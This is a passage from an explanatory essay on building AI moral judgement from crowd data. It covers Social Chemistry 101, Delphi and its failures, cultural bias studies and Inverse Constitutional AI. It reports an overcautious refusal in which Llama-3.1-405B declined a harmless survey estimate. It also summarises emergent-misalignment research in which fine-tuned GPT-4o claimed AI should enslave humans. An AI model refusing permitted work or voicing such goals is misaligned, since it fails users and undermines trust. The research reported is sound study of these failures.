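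Lee and Goldwasser then trained models to predict the verdicts of 30 active forum users. Adding the rules raised the score from 59.1 to 59.7 out of 100, a difference no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The artificial opposites may have diluted the useful rules, and each user had fewer than 500 training examples on average. Still, the result gives little reason to think that a list of relevant rules reveals which side a person will take.

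### What a rule loses without its situation

The collection stores each rule beside the situation that prompted it, a link that is lost if only the rules are copied. The rows below come from *social chemestry 101*, a public copy of the data on Hugging Face.

| Situation, shortened | Rule | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "sorry you feel that way" | It's good to say you're sorry. | Over 90% |
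| Dating a sister-in-law's best friend and ruining their friendship | It's okay to pursue a romantic interest. | Over 90% |
| Not wanting to pay a particular bill | You should always pay your bills. | Over 90% |
| Apologising in person for cheating on someone long ago | Apologizing for something you did a long time ago is a waste of time. | 75–90% |

"Sorry you feel that way" is often a way of not apologising, so nearly everyone could accept the rule and still think the narrator behaved badly. The same is true of the romance, because the rule leaves out the ruined friendship. In both rows the expected agreement is with the general rule, and a reader who sees only the rule may assume that the original conduct had the same support. The rule about bills has a different problem, because its writer added "always", which would cover a bill that is fraudulent or was sent to the wrong person.

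Rules can also conflict when they are separated from their situations. "It's good to speak up when someone's doing something harmful to someone else" came from a situation in which the narrator had not told a woman that her boyfriend was cheating on her. "It is good to stay out of other's personal business" came from one in which the narrator had said nothing to a friend about her sex toys. Both rules have the highest agreement label. They are easy to reconcile when the situations are included, because the woman has an interest in knowing about the cheating and nobody needs to discuss the sex toys. But someone who has just learned of an affair and reads only the two rules gets opposite advice.

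Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) later tried to restore the circumstances these rules leave out. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, they took actions from the rules and had language models write contexts that make each action more or less acceptable. Setting a fire, for example, becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". GPT-3 wrote the first examples, a smaller model was trained on them, and a filter trained on human ratings removed weak ones over several rounds. The final collection has 578,000 contexts for 115,000 actions. People who checked a sample of 1,000 found 85.9 percent of the contexts valid, which implies that around 80,000 in the full collection are invalid.

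These contexts show how easily a bare rule can fail, but they don't reveal what the original worker had in mind. It is safer to ask the person who wants advice. *ClarifyDelphi* (2022) trains a model to do this. Given "lie to my friend", the model looks for the question whose answer would most strengthen or weaken the default judgement. For the broken dinner date, asking why you stayed away would be more useful than asking which restaurant you had booked.

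### Whose norms the rules express

Only 137 workers helped build the collection. Of these, 89 percent identified as white and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues limit their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America, but rules such as "It's wrong not to get your children haircuts" don't state that limit.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested who shares these judgements by asking 612 online volunteers to judge 300 items from the collection. They then calculated the correlation between each group's average answers and the original labels, with 1 being perfect. The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for those in African and Islamic countries and 0.45 for those in Latin America. GPT-4's answers showed a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.74 with the English-speaking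 group's answers and 0.47 with those of each of the other two groups.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the number of volunteers. English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 answers, or about 28 per item, while Latin America supplied 281, or fewer than one per item. Averages based on so few answers are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation even when two groups think alike. However, the Baltic countries scored 0.73 with only 140 answers, so a small sample does not always produce a low score. The results also do not divide neatly between the West and everyone else, since the "Confucian" group of countries scored 0.75 and Protestant Europe scored 0.65.

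Galarnyk and colleagues used the 400 rules with many labels to compare people with eleven language models from 2023 and 2024. They asked each model how many people would agree with a rule and measured how far its answer was from the most common human answer on a five-point scale. All eleven models were closest to people under 40. Eight were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, but that group had only 15 members. The other three were closest to people earning under $30,000. The evidence that the models tilt towards the young is therefore stronger than the evidence that they tilt towards the affluent.

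The models agreed with one another more than the workers did, but still weakly, with an alpha between 0.109 and 0.155. Their answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Adding a short description to each option increased Llama-3.1-8B's distance from the human answer from less than one step to about two and a half. For some rules, the models gave no estimate. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, refused to estimate how many people think it normal for married couples to have sex, citing the protection of minors.

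More recent models can still be swayed by a narrator's mood. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added a feeling to each of 4,678 situations with contested norms, as in "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Seven models rated the situations for acceptability from 1 to 7. Positive feelings raised the ratings of Qwen-3-8B, the most sensitive model, by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. The ratings of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed much less, and those of human raters showed no systematic shift. "Contested" here depends on the collection's agreement labels, so in most cases it means that one worker expected people to disagree.

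In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) studied the reasons models give for their choices. They fine-tuned three small models on the collection's rules about fairness and cheating, or on reversed versions written by another model. After training on reversed rules, LLaMA-3.2-11B usually justified its choices by self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, while Qwen-3.5-9B mostly kept to moral reasons. LLaMA returned to moral reasons when instructed to be honest and fair. After training on the original rules, the share of LLaMA's answers that were both correct and consistent with the rule it stated fell from 90.3 to 67.4 percent, although the two automated judges often disagreed about consistency.

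Nguyen and colleagues wrote dilemmas in which the safe action was always the harmless one. They left out cases where following a rule causes harm, such as revealing a friend's secret to obey "be honest".

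## Training a model on verdicts

People can turn particular judgements into general advice without writing any rules. They train a language model on many situations, each with a verdict that people gave, to return a verdict on any action a user types in. The best-known system of this kind is Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues put online in October 2021 and described in its final form in 2025. Its public demo received more than four million queries.

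Jiang and colleagues had two reasons for preferring verdicts to rules. The first is that computers apply abstract rules badly when the rules conflict. "Lying to protect my loved one's feelings" falls under a rule against lying and a rule against hurting people you love, and neither rule determines which takes priority. The second is that researchers who choose the rules impose their own values. Using a large collection of other people's views reduces this influence but, they admit, does not remove it.

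### Where 1.7 million judgements came from

Delphi learned from a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) breaks it down by source.

| Source | What it supplies | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Actions taken from rules of thumb | 971,620 |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Whole rules, and reversed rules, to accept or reject | 477,514 |
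| Moral Stories | Good and bad actions from short stories | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Online posts judged for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios chosen to be uncontroversial | 20,948 |

About 87 percent of the entries come from Social Chemistry 101, whose 137 workers wrote 292,000 rules. A program turned each rule into several training examples, roughly five on average. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became a statement to accept, and its reversal, "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", became a statement to reject. The program also extracted the actions from rules, rephrased them as questions, attached the original situations and varied the grammar. The 1.7 million entries therefore come from far fewer human judgements.

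The program also chose some of the wording. In ETHICS and the bias corpus, workers labelled an item as good or bad, or as offensive or not, and the program picked a matching phrase from a list the researchers had written.

The same process can make a verdict broader. In one example from Moral Stories, Mike fails a big test and goes to a boxing gym to let out his frustration by hitting heavy bags. The Norm Bank contains this full version, a version without his motive, and a version with only the trip to the gym. All three carry the verdict "It's fine", which is right because going to a boxing gym is fine even without that motive. But if an action is acceptable only because of its motive, training on the shortest version teaches the model to accept the action in general.

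### How the model learns a verdict

Delphi started from T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers. An earlier project had trained T5-11B further on common-sense questions to make a model called UNICORN, and Jiang and colleagues then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank. They wanted the common-sense stage because moral judgement often depends on facts. For example, judging whether it is acceptable to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what a live wire does. But this stage made little difference to the model's accuracy at separating bad actions from the rest, which was 93.5 percent with it and 93.3 percent without it.

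The model handles three kinds of question:

- In free-form mode, the user describes an action, and the model returns a label (good, discretionary or bad) with a short phrase such as "it's rude". "Discretionary" means that the choice is up to the individual.
- In yes/no mode, the user enters a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and the model agrees or disagrees.
- In relative mode, the user enters two actions, and the model picks the more acceptable one. Jiang and colleagues did not intend people to use Delphi this way and left the mode out of their main results.

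Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, describe the usual way to train such a model. For situations s₁, s₂, … with human answers j₁, j₂, …, training makes this sum as small as possible:

−log p(j₁ | s₁) − log p(j₂ | s₂) − …

The sum grows whenever the model assigns a low probability to a person's answer. Suppose many people judge the same action and a share q call it bad. If the model assigns "bad" the probability p, the average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. A model trained perfectly on such data would therefore reproduce the vote share.

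The user sees only one label and one phrase. If the model returns the most likely answer, its output omits the disagreement it has learned between people's judgements, as a majority verdict would.

### What the 92.8 percent measures

The main result is that Delphi gave the right verdict on 92.8 percent of held-out items, against 60.2 percent for GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models. The breakdown in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* shows that these two figures measure different things. For the first, a majority of three crowdworkers decided whether each of Delphi's phrases was plausible, while for the second, a program checked GPT-3's labels against those in the Norm Bank. The table separates the two measures, averaging free-form and yes/no questions.

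| System | Phrases that people accepted | Labels that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% | 95.8% |
| GPT-3, shown 30 examples | 82.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-3, shown 3 examples | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| GPT-3, shown no examples | not tested | 60.2% |
| Always the most common label | not tested | 58.1% |

GPT-3 without examples hardly did better than a program that always gives the same answer. With 30 examples in its prompt, it came within ten points of Delphi on the phrases. Jiang and colleagues later tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without examples, which scored 79.4 and 79.5 percent. Delphi did better than the models of its time, but GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would perform.

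In the matching labels, "good" and "discretionary" also count as the same answer. When the researchers kept them apart, Delphi's accuracy on free-form questions fell from 93.5 to 80.4 percent. They merged the two because the boundary between them is often unclear, as with eating apples. But for advice, "you ought to do this" and "this is up to you" are very different answers.

The held-out items come from the same collections as the training items, so a high score means that Delphi agrees with similar workers about similar cases. Much of this ability seems to come from the base model. A smaller version of Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on 0.1 percent of the data, or about 1,400 examples, and 93.2 percent after training on all of it.

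The kind of example mattered more than the number. Jiang and colleagues trained one model only on bare actions such as "speaking", and another on a mixture one-seventh the size that included detailed actions such as "speaking loudly in a library". The model trained on the mixture scored 89.7 percent, and the other scored 87.1 percent. This is good evidence that a model learns when a verdict stops applying by training on cases with different circumstances, and that adding more bare verdicts is a poor substitute.

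### A bear with and without a reason

Delphi often changes its verdict when the user adds a circumstance.

| What the user types | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |

The second and third lines differ by one word, so Delphi is responding to more than the presence of a child. It also judges mowing the lawn late at night to be unacceptable, but acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere". To test this, the researchers wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple ones. Delphi judged 88.7 percent correctly, compared with 72.6 percent for GPT-3 when given 30 examples and 75.4 percent when given three. When a detail changed, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, but the size of the change matched in only 74.5 percent of cases.

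The first line of the table matters most for general advice, because the user gives no reason for killing the bear and Delphi still returns a verdict. Taken literally, that verdict covers every killing of a bear, including the one in the second line, which Delphi accepts. It makes more sense as a default, meaning that killing a bear is wrong unless something justifies it, but Delphi's output leaves out that condition. Delphi has no answer that means "it depends why", because "discretionary" leaves the choice to the individual whatever the reason.

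A verdict on a bare action also depends on what people imagine when they read it. In symbols,

P(wrong | action) = Σ P(circumstance | action) × P(wrong | action, circumstance).

In an invented example, 60 percent of readers asked about "killing a bear" picture a hunter killing it for sport, 25 percent picture self-defence and 15 percent picture someone ending an injured bear's suffering. If 85 percent of people condemn killing for sport, 5 percent condemn self-defence and 30 percent condemn mercy killing, about 57 percent will call "killing a bear" wrong. In a region with frequent bear attacks, 30 percent might picture sport, 55 percent self-defence and 15 percent mercy killing. About 33 percent would then call it wrong, which reverses the majority verdict, even though people in both places condemn each kind of killing at the same rates.

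Jiang and colleagues intended Delphi to predict judgements, not to give advice. But when it responds to "breaking a promise to a friend" with "it's wrong", it is in effect giving general advice. The rule behind that answer isn't written down, so nobody can check its wording for a missing exception. Users can find its limits only by typing in one variation after another.

### Failures

Such variations soon turned up mistakes, many of which Jiang and colleagues published themselves.

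| What the user types | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Practising drums at 12:00pm or 12:15pm | Okay |
| Practising drums at 12:30pm | Rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel |
| Torturing a cat if others don't see it | Okay |
| Performing genocide | Wrong |
| Performing genocide if it creates jobs | Okay |
| Telling someone to "break a leg" | Rude |
| Eating with your left hand in India | Normal |

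The genocide verdict shows a weakness in the method. Talk of creating jobs usually accompanies good actions, and adding it was enough to reverse the model's verdict on genocide. Training only requires the model to reproduce the answers people gave to the examples, few of which resembled this one, so the model doesn't have to weigh the jobs against the deaths as a person would.

The researchers also tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of the statements overall, and 6.1 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", Delphi rejected 0.2 percent overall.

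Jiang and colleagues count every rejection as bias, but some may describe the fact that in many places poor people can't exercise all of these rights in practice. Changing one word had such a large effect because "have the right" can describe how the world is or how it ought to be. The model received no instruction about which meaning to judge, and a user who reads "no" can't tell which meaning the answer addresses.

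To reduce these errors, the researchers asked workers to correct Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public demo, many of them about gender, race or religion. A model also trained on these corrections rejected 0.7 percent of the original statements. This works, but someone has to notice what is missing from the examples and decide which topics need more of them.

### Adding ten explicit rules

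The 2025 version of the study also tests a hybrid of Delphi and written rules. The rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to list the principles that most thoughtful people already use, such as not killing, not causing pain and not deceiving. Jiang and colleagues chose Gert's list to show that the combination is possible, and state that they do not endorse his list over others.

The hybrid first splits "shooting a bear to save your child" into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". GPT-3 writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and Delphi judges the original, the paraphrases and the parts. Another model lists likely motives and consequences, and a program searches these for words connected with Gert's rules. If protection features more strongly than killing, for example, the program usually marks the action as neutral.

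The resulting judgements may contradict one another, so the hybrid keeps the set with the highest score. Each judgement kept adds three points if it is a Delphi verdict on the whole action or on a paraphrase of it, and one point if it is a verdict on part of the action or comes from a rule. Each contradictory pair adds one point if the hybrid drops at least one of the two. The final verdict is the majority vote among the remaining judgements.

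Suppose Delphi calls "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay, and four judgements worth one point each contradict it. Keeping all five earns 3 + 4 = 7 points. Keeping only Delphi's verdict also earns 3 + 4 = 7, where the 4 is for the resolved contradictions. Dropping Delphi's verdict earns 4 + 4 = 8, so the hybrid drops it and the answer becomes "wrong". With only three opposing judgements, all three choices would tie at 6. The weights therefore determine how many opposing judgements it takes to overrule Delphi, and the researchers chose the weights that worked best on trial data.

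The hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries that users of the demo had entered, and 2.0 percent less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. Unlike Delphi alone, it also lets a reader trace which judgements led to the verdict. But the gain is modest, and the hybrid loses some of the neutrality that Jiang and colleagues wanted, because somebody has to choose the ten rules and connect them to particular words.

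### Is a verdict already a prescription?

Talat and colleagues argue that a verdict on a new situation is already a prescription, and that an average of opinions is the wrong basis for one. They compare averaging to a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. That worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. Talat and colleagues deny that moral questions have answers of this kind, and point out that in parts of Europe most people hold prejudices against Roma. A model trained on opinions there could return those prejudices as verdicts.

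Jiang and colleagues use almost the same comparison to defend pooling. They suggest that if objective moral truths exist, averaging many judgements may approach them, just as averaging many guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If no such truths exist, the pooled judgements are still what people construct a morality from. They don't take a side between these views. But averaging cancels out only errors that differ from person to person, so a shared prejudice would remain.

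Jiang and colleagues also reject the claim that Delphi's answers necessarily tell people what to do. The World Values Survey has reported the moral opinions of thousands of people since 1981, and its organisers do not endorse those opinions by reporting them. They argue that Delphi's answers can likewise be read as reports of people's opinions, and that anyone who wants to treat the answers as binding needs a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues do not offer. They warned users that the demo was for research only, and in 2025 they wrote that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" for everyday decisions.

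The comparison would be convincing if Delphi's answers named a population and gave percentages, as survey results do. An answer such as "most of the American crowdworkers we asked would probably call this wrong" would remove much of the confusion.

It would not answer a further objection about debate. Societies change their moral views when people challenge the accepted ones, as opponents of slavery did. Talat and colleagues call a moral model built from existing opinions "populism without democracy", because it appeals to a majority without letting anyone argue or vote. People can ask a worker who writes a rule to defend it. But when Delphi judges a new action, it combines many workers' answers into a verdict that none of them gave or knows about, so a user who disagrees has nobody to argue with.

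Talat and colleagues also argue that a moral code built from conflicting judgements will contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers routinely begin with inconsistent intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They are right that the starting judgements need not agree, but philosophers then reconcile them. Delphi's training contains no such step, though the hybrid is a first attempt to add one.

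Talat and colleagues also found verdicts that are not about morality. Delphi returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both if you're Mormon and if you're pregnant. The first answer reflects a religious rule and the second a medical concern. Someone outside the religion has no reason to follow the first, but the answers look identical because Delphi doesn't explain them.

### Whose morality Delphi learned

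If Delphi turns verdicts into something like general principles, it should be possible to identify them. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır tried to do this in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* by giving Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use with people. They rewrote the questions as statements that Delphi could accept or reject. Because its answers depended on wording, they used several versions of most statements. They scored a neutral answer as half a point.

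On the first questionnaire, Delphi gave the most weight to personal rights and freedoms, followed by religious purity, and the least to community. On the second, it ranked care and fairness above authority, purity and loyalty. The third measures two parts of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good. Delphi agreed with every statement that all people's welfare matters equally, but with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good.

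Earlier research had found similar priorities among young, liberal and highly educated Americans, roughly the group that supplied the training judgements. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi mirrors its annotators. The match is suggestive, but they inferred the annotators' views from general statistics about crowdworkers because nobody had given the annotators the same questionnaires.

Delphi's answers to longer stories fit the pattern less well. It approved of pulling a switch to divert a runaway streetcar so that it kills one worker instead of five, although it had rejected every statement in favour of such harm. It condemned a family for cooking and eating its dog after a car killed it, although people who put personal freedom first tend to tolerate this. It also called 11 of 16 mere breaches of convention "wrong", including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. Human respondents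 had rated these breaches 0.2 on average on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4.

The questionnaires summarize Delphi's tendencies fairly well but predict its next verdict poorly. Fraser and colleagues accept that people are inconsistent too. But they quote another critic's remark that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," and expect more consistency from software that gives everyone the same answers.

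Abortion is their clearest example of what a single verdict leaves out. An early version of Delphi answered "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later version with "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll, 59 percent of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39 percent wanted it to be illegal. Neither answer shows the user this division. Jiang and colleagues reply that no model can represent every viewpoint at once. That is true of a model that returns one verdict, but a model could also report the division by predicting the spread of votes, as Lourie and colleagues' models did.

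### What current developers have learned

Delphi was built only to give verdicts. Developers also train today's chatbots on particular answers, but those chatbots write code, discuss grief and plan holidays too, so training on one kind of example can change how they behave in a quite different task. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes one form of this, called emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one domain starts to misbehave in unrelated ones.

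Betley and colleagues showed the effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

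In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers contained the same flawed code, but a model trained on them did not become broadly misaligned. The apparent reason for an answer therefore affected what the model learned from it. A bare moral verdict such as "it's wrong" fits many reasons, so a model trained on such verdicts may generalise from a reason that nobody intended. However, the experiment used deliberately harmful answers, so it does not show that ordinary moral verdicts have comparable effects.

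A developer who checks only a model's overall rate of misbehaviour could also miss what the model has learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misbehaviour, and finds that two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in very different ways.

Anthropic now explains its principles to its Claude models instead of only listing them. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), the company says it does this because it wants the models to use good judgement in situations nobody foresaw, and thinks they need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to do so. It keeps firm rules for a few especially high-stakes behaviours, because such rules make a model more predictable and easier to test.

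Anthropic also warns in the constitution that narrow training can generalise badly. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this is not in the person's interest, the model might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Anthropic reports no experiment on this rule.

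## Extracting a list of principles from many choices

The crowdworkers behind Social Chemistry 101 wrote rules from one situation at a time, and Delphi learned from many judgements without stating any rule. A third method draws explicit principles from many choices. A language model proposes principles that could explain the choices, and a program keeps those that fit best. The result is a short list that people can read and dispute, and that researchers can test on new cases. This resembles the explication that Rawls had in mind, except that a language model proposes the principles.

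*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that later work builds on. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to grade and improve a chatbot's answers. The inverse method starts with people's choices and derives a list of principles from them.

The data are pairs of chatbot replies, each with a record of which reply somebody preferred. People often prefer a reply because it is more accurate or clearer. Only some of the choices are moral, such as choosing the less harmful of two replies to a prompt that invites harm. The experiments therefore show how well the method recovers the pattern in a set of choices, but leave open whether it would find good moral principles.

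### From choices to a list

The method builds the list in five steps and uses a sixth to test it:

1. Propose. A model sees one pair of replies and the choice, and suggests rules of ten words or fewer that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output". One prompt asks for rules that pick out bad features, because a single prompt did not produce enough variety.
2. Cluster. A program converts each rule into a string of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups rules with similar numbers.
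3. Remove duplicates. The program keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test. For every remaining rule and every pair, a model records which reply the rule favours, or that the rule does not apply.
5. Select. The program drops rules that apply to fewer than 10 percent of the pairs and rules that do not help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few, usually five.
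6. Reconstruct. A model receives the list and a pair of replies, and picks one. The researchers compare its picks with people's choices.

In symbols, the aim is to find the list c that maximises

agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c,

where p stands for people's choices and p_M(c) for the choices that model M makes when told to follow c. Without the limit n, a list could contain a separate rule for every pair, which would reproduce the choices and explain nothing. On one artificial data set, agreement rose from 52 percent with one rule to 75 percent with three and 87 percent with five, but only to 90 percent with ten.

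Much of the method's accuracy depends on testing the rules, because a model's first explanation of a choice is a guess and many of these guesses are wrong. When Findeis and colleagues skipped testing and selection and kept rules at random, agreement on the same data fell from 87 to 52 percent, about the level expected by chance.

### How well the lists reproduce people's choices

Findeis and colleagues first used artificial data, where they knew which rules lay behind the choices. One set of 30 pairs followed arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In another set, the truthful, helpful or polite reply always won, and the researchers then reversed these choices. They also reversed the choices in AlpacaEval, a public collection of 648 pairs, each judged by four people.

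| Choices to reproduce | Model | Without a list | With the extracted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Better reply wins | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 92% |
| Worse reply wins | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, people's choices | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, choices reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |

The AlpacaEval figures come from 65 held-out pairs. The artificial data had no held-out pairs, so those figures are less demanding.

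GPT-4o matched people's actual choices slightly more often without the list, because it could already predict which replies people tend to like. A high score on ordinary preferences is therefore weak evidence that the list is good. Moral verdicts would raise the same problem, since a current model will label standing up a friend for a better invitation as wrong whatever list it receives. The reversed choices are a better test because the model cannot reproduce them from its training alone. With the list, GPT-4o's accuracy on them rose from 27 to 66 percent, which shows that the list contained information about the choices, although the model still got a third of them wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose only from 36 to 39 percent with the same lists.

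A list also depends on whose choices it was extracted from. Findeis and colleagues took 30 choices by people born in one region and 80 by people born in another from PRISM, a collection of conversations. A list extracted from the first group's choices reproduced 77 percent of those choices, while the second group's list reproduced 50 percent of the first group's choices. The principles in the first group's lists mostly favored short replies, and those in the second group's lists often favored more detail. However, the researchers chose these groups because they were known to differ, and they tested each group's list on the same choices it was extracted from.

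A principle can also fit all the questions it was drawn from and still give poor advice on a different kind of question. Findeis and colleagues extracted some lists of principles from 100 choices of the more helpful reply and others from 100 choices of the less harmful one. The lists about harm, which included principles against promoting illegal acts, transferred poorly to the choices about helpfulness.

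### Rules that fit for the wrong reasons

The list that best matches people's actual choices in AlpacaEval begins by saying to select the response that "includes redundant information". Probably no participant thinks redundancy is good. In a larger test, a rule favouring the reply that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97 percent of the pairs in PRISM and matched people's choices in 58 percent of those. People may have preferred longer replies because they contained more useful facts, and the rule would still fit.

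Such a rule describes the data, which makes it a useful warning to anyone about to train a chatbot on these choices, but it is bad advice on how to write. Findeis and colleagues stress that a principle can match people's choices even if nobody used it to choose. This is the same gap between description and prescription, and it is easy to overlook here because the extracted rules are already written as instructions.

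Other rules fail because they are too narrow. The best list for one user of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, includes a rule to prefer the response that "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'". *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) found a rule about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. It notes that when a program picks one rule at random from each group, a poor rule can displace a better one with nearly the same meaning. As a first remedy, it rewrites the prompt to ask for more general rules. This makes narrow rules less likely, but it also encourages the model to go beyond the choice it has seen.

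*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how little a single choice reveals about the reason behind it. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Two replies politely ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator wrote that the other reply seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English". Given only this choice, a model might infer instead that people like detail.

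Bell and colleagues therefore extract principles from annotators' written reasons, and add others from general statements about how people want AI to behave. They showed 51 people the resulting list and a list from Inverse Constitutional AI. For personal use, 41 preferred the new list and 10 preferred the Inverse Constitutional AI list. On moral grounding, 43 rated the new list higher, 2 rated it lower, and 6 rated the two equally. When 50 other people rated the principles one at a time, the new ones did no better, and those from Inverse Constitutional AI scored slightly higher for fairness. People apparently valued the new list's range of topics.

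The comparison does not isolate the benefit of asking for reasons, because half of the new list came from the general statements, which the older method did not use. Those statements also contained most of the moral content. Words connected with fairness appeared in 11.5 percent of them, but in only 0.7 percent of the reasons people gave for choosing between replies. People rarely object to unfairness when both replies are fair, so a list drawn from everyday choices can omit values that almost everyone holds.

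This omission can affect a model's behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, one on each list, and gave both 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model trained on the new list made harmful or violent suggestions in 11 percent of its answers, compared with 37 percent for the other model.

A different remedy is to have models generate possible reasons. In *Democratic ICAI*, Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026) have a model debate each choice as several characters, then extract principles from the competing explanations. They report that their method predicts preferences in creative tasks better on average than earlier methods, and that language models comparing the lists of principles ranked theirs higher. The debate may well uncover considerations that a single explanation would miss. But the people who made the choices take no part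 in it, so it produces plausible reasons without showing which ones those people had. Creative writing is also very different from moral advice, so the results may not carry over.

### Coverage and accuracy

To decide which principles to keep, we need a way to score them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures. Coverage is the fraction of cases to which a principle applies. Accuracy is the fraction of those cases in which the principle gives the same verdict as people did. The paper's cases are pairs of replies, but the measures also work for the majority verdicts in the dinner survey. Most respondents accepted the hospital (C), the first aid (D), the overtime (E) and the day's notice (G), and most condemned the other four.

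| Principle | Cases covered | Coverage | Accuracy | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your promises | A to H | 8/8 | 4/8 | 0 |
| You may break a small promise when someone needs urgent help | C, D | 2/8 | 2/2 | 2 |
| Do not break a promise for your own convenience | A, B, G | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Do not break a promise for your own convenience without notice | A, B | 2/8 | 2/2 | 2 |

Adding "without notice" raises the accuracy of the principle about convenience from 2/3 to 2/2 by excluding case G, its only error. Narrowing the scope is often the easiest way to make a principle more accurate. But 2/2 is weak evidence, since random verdicts would get both cases right a quarter of the time. The new clause also exists only because of case G, so only held-out cases can show whether notice matters more generally.

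By these figures, "Keep your promises" does no better than chance, and Inverse Constitutional AI would drop it. Its score is low mainly because the survey's cases involve excuses for breaking a promise. If the survey had eight more cases, in which you broke a promise for no reason, and most people condemned all eight, accuracy would rise to 12/16 without anyone changing their mind. Accuracy depends on the mix of cases, as the weights in the Moral Machine did.

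Accuracy also leaves out the size of each majority. The principles about urgent help and convenience without notice both have an accuracy of 2/2, but the first matches 192 of the 200 individual answers in the cases it covers (96 percent), while the second matches 162 of 200 (81 percent).

Researchers can adjust the score to favour principles that apply more often. Bell and colleagues divide the number of correct verdicts by the number of covered cases plus a constant α. In the dinner example, "Keep your promises" scores 4/(8 + α) and the principle about urgent help scores 2/(2 + α), so the broader principle, "Keep your promises", scores higher only when α is above 4. The votes don't determine α, so the researcher who sets it chooses how general the advice will be.

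Clifford and colleagues' results show that a perfect score on a few cases can be misleading. When the model DeepSeek v3.1 extracted principles from AlpacaEval, the median principle covered about two of the 520 training pairs and had an accuracy of 100 percent. On average, these principles were 88 percent accurate on the training pairs but 59 percent accurate on held-out pairs.

### When principles conflict

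Even accurate principles may not settle a case. Suppose the list contains "Keep your promises", the permission to give urgent help, and the principle about convenience without notice. In case C, where your parent was taken to hospital, "Keep your promises" implies that missing dinner was wrong, but the permission implies that it was acceptable. A majority vote among the principles that apply ends in a tie. A priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies, gives "acceptable".

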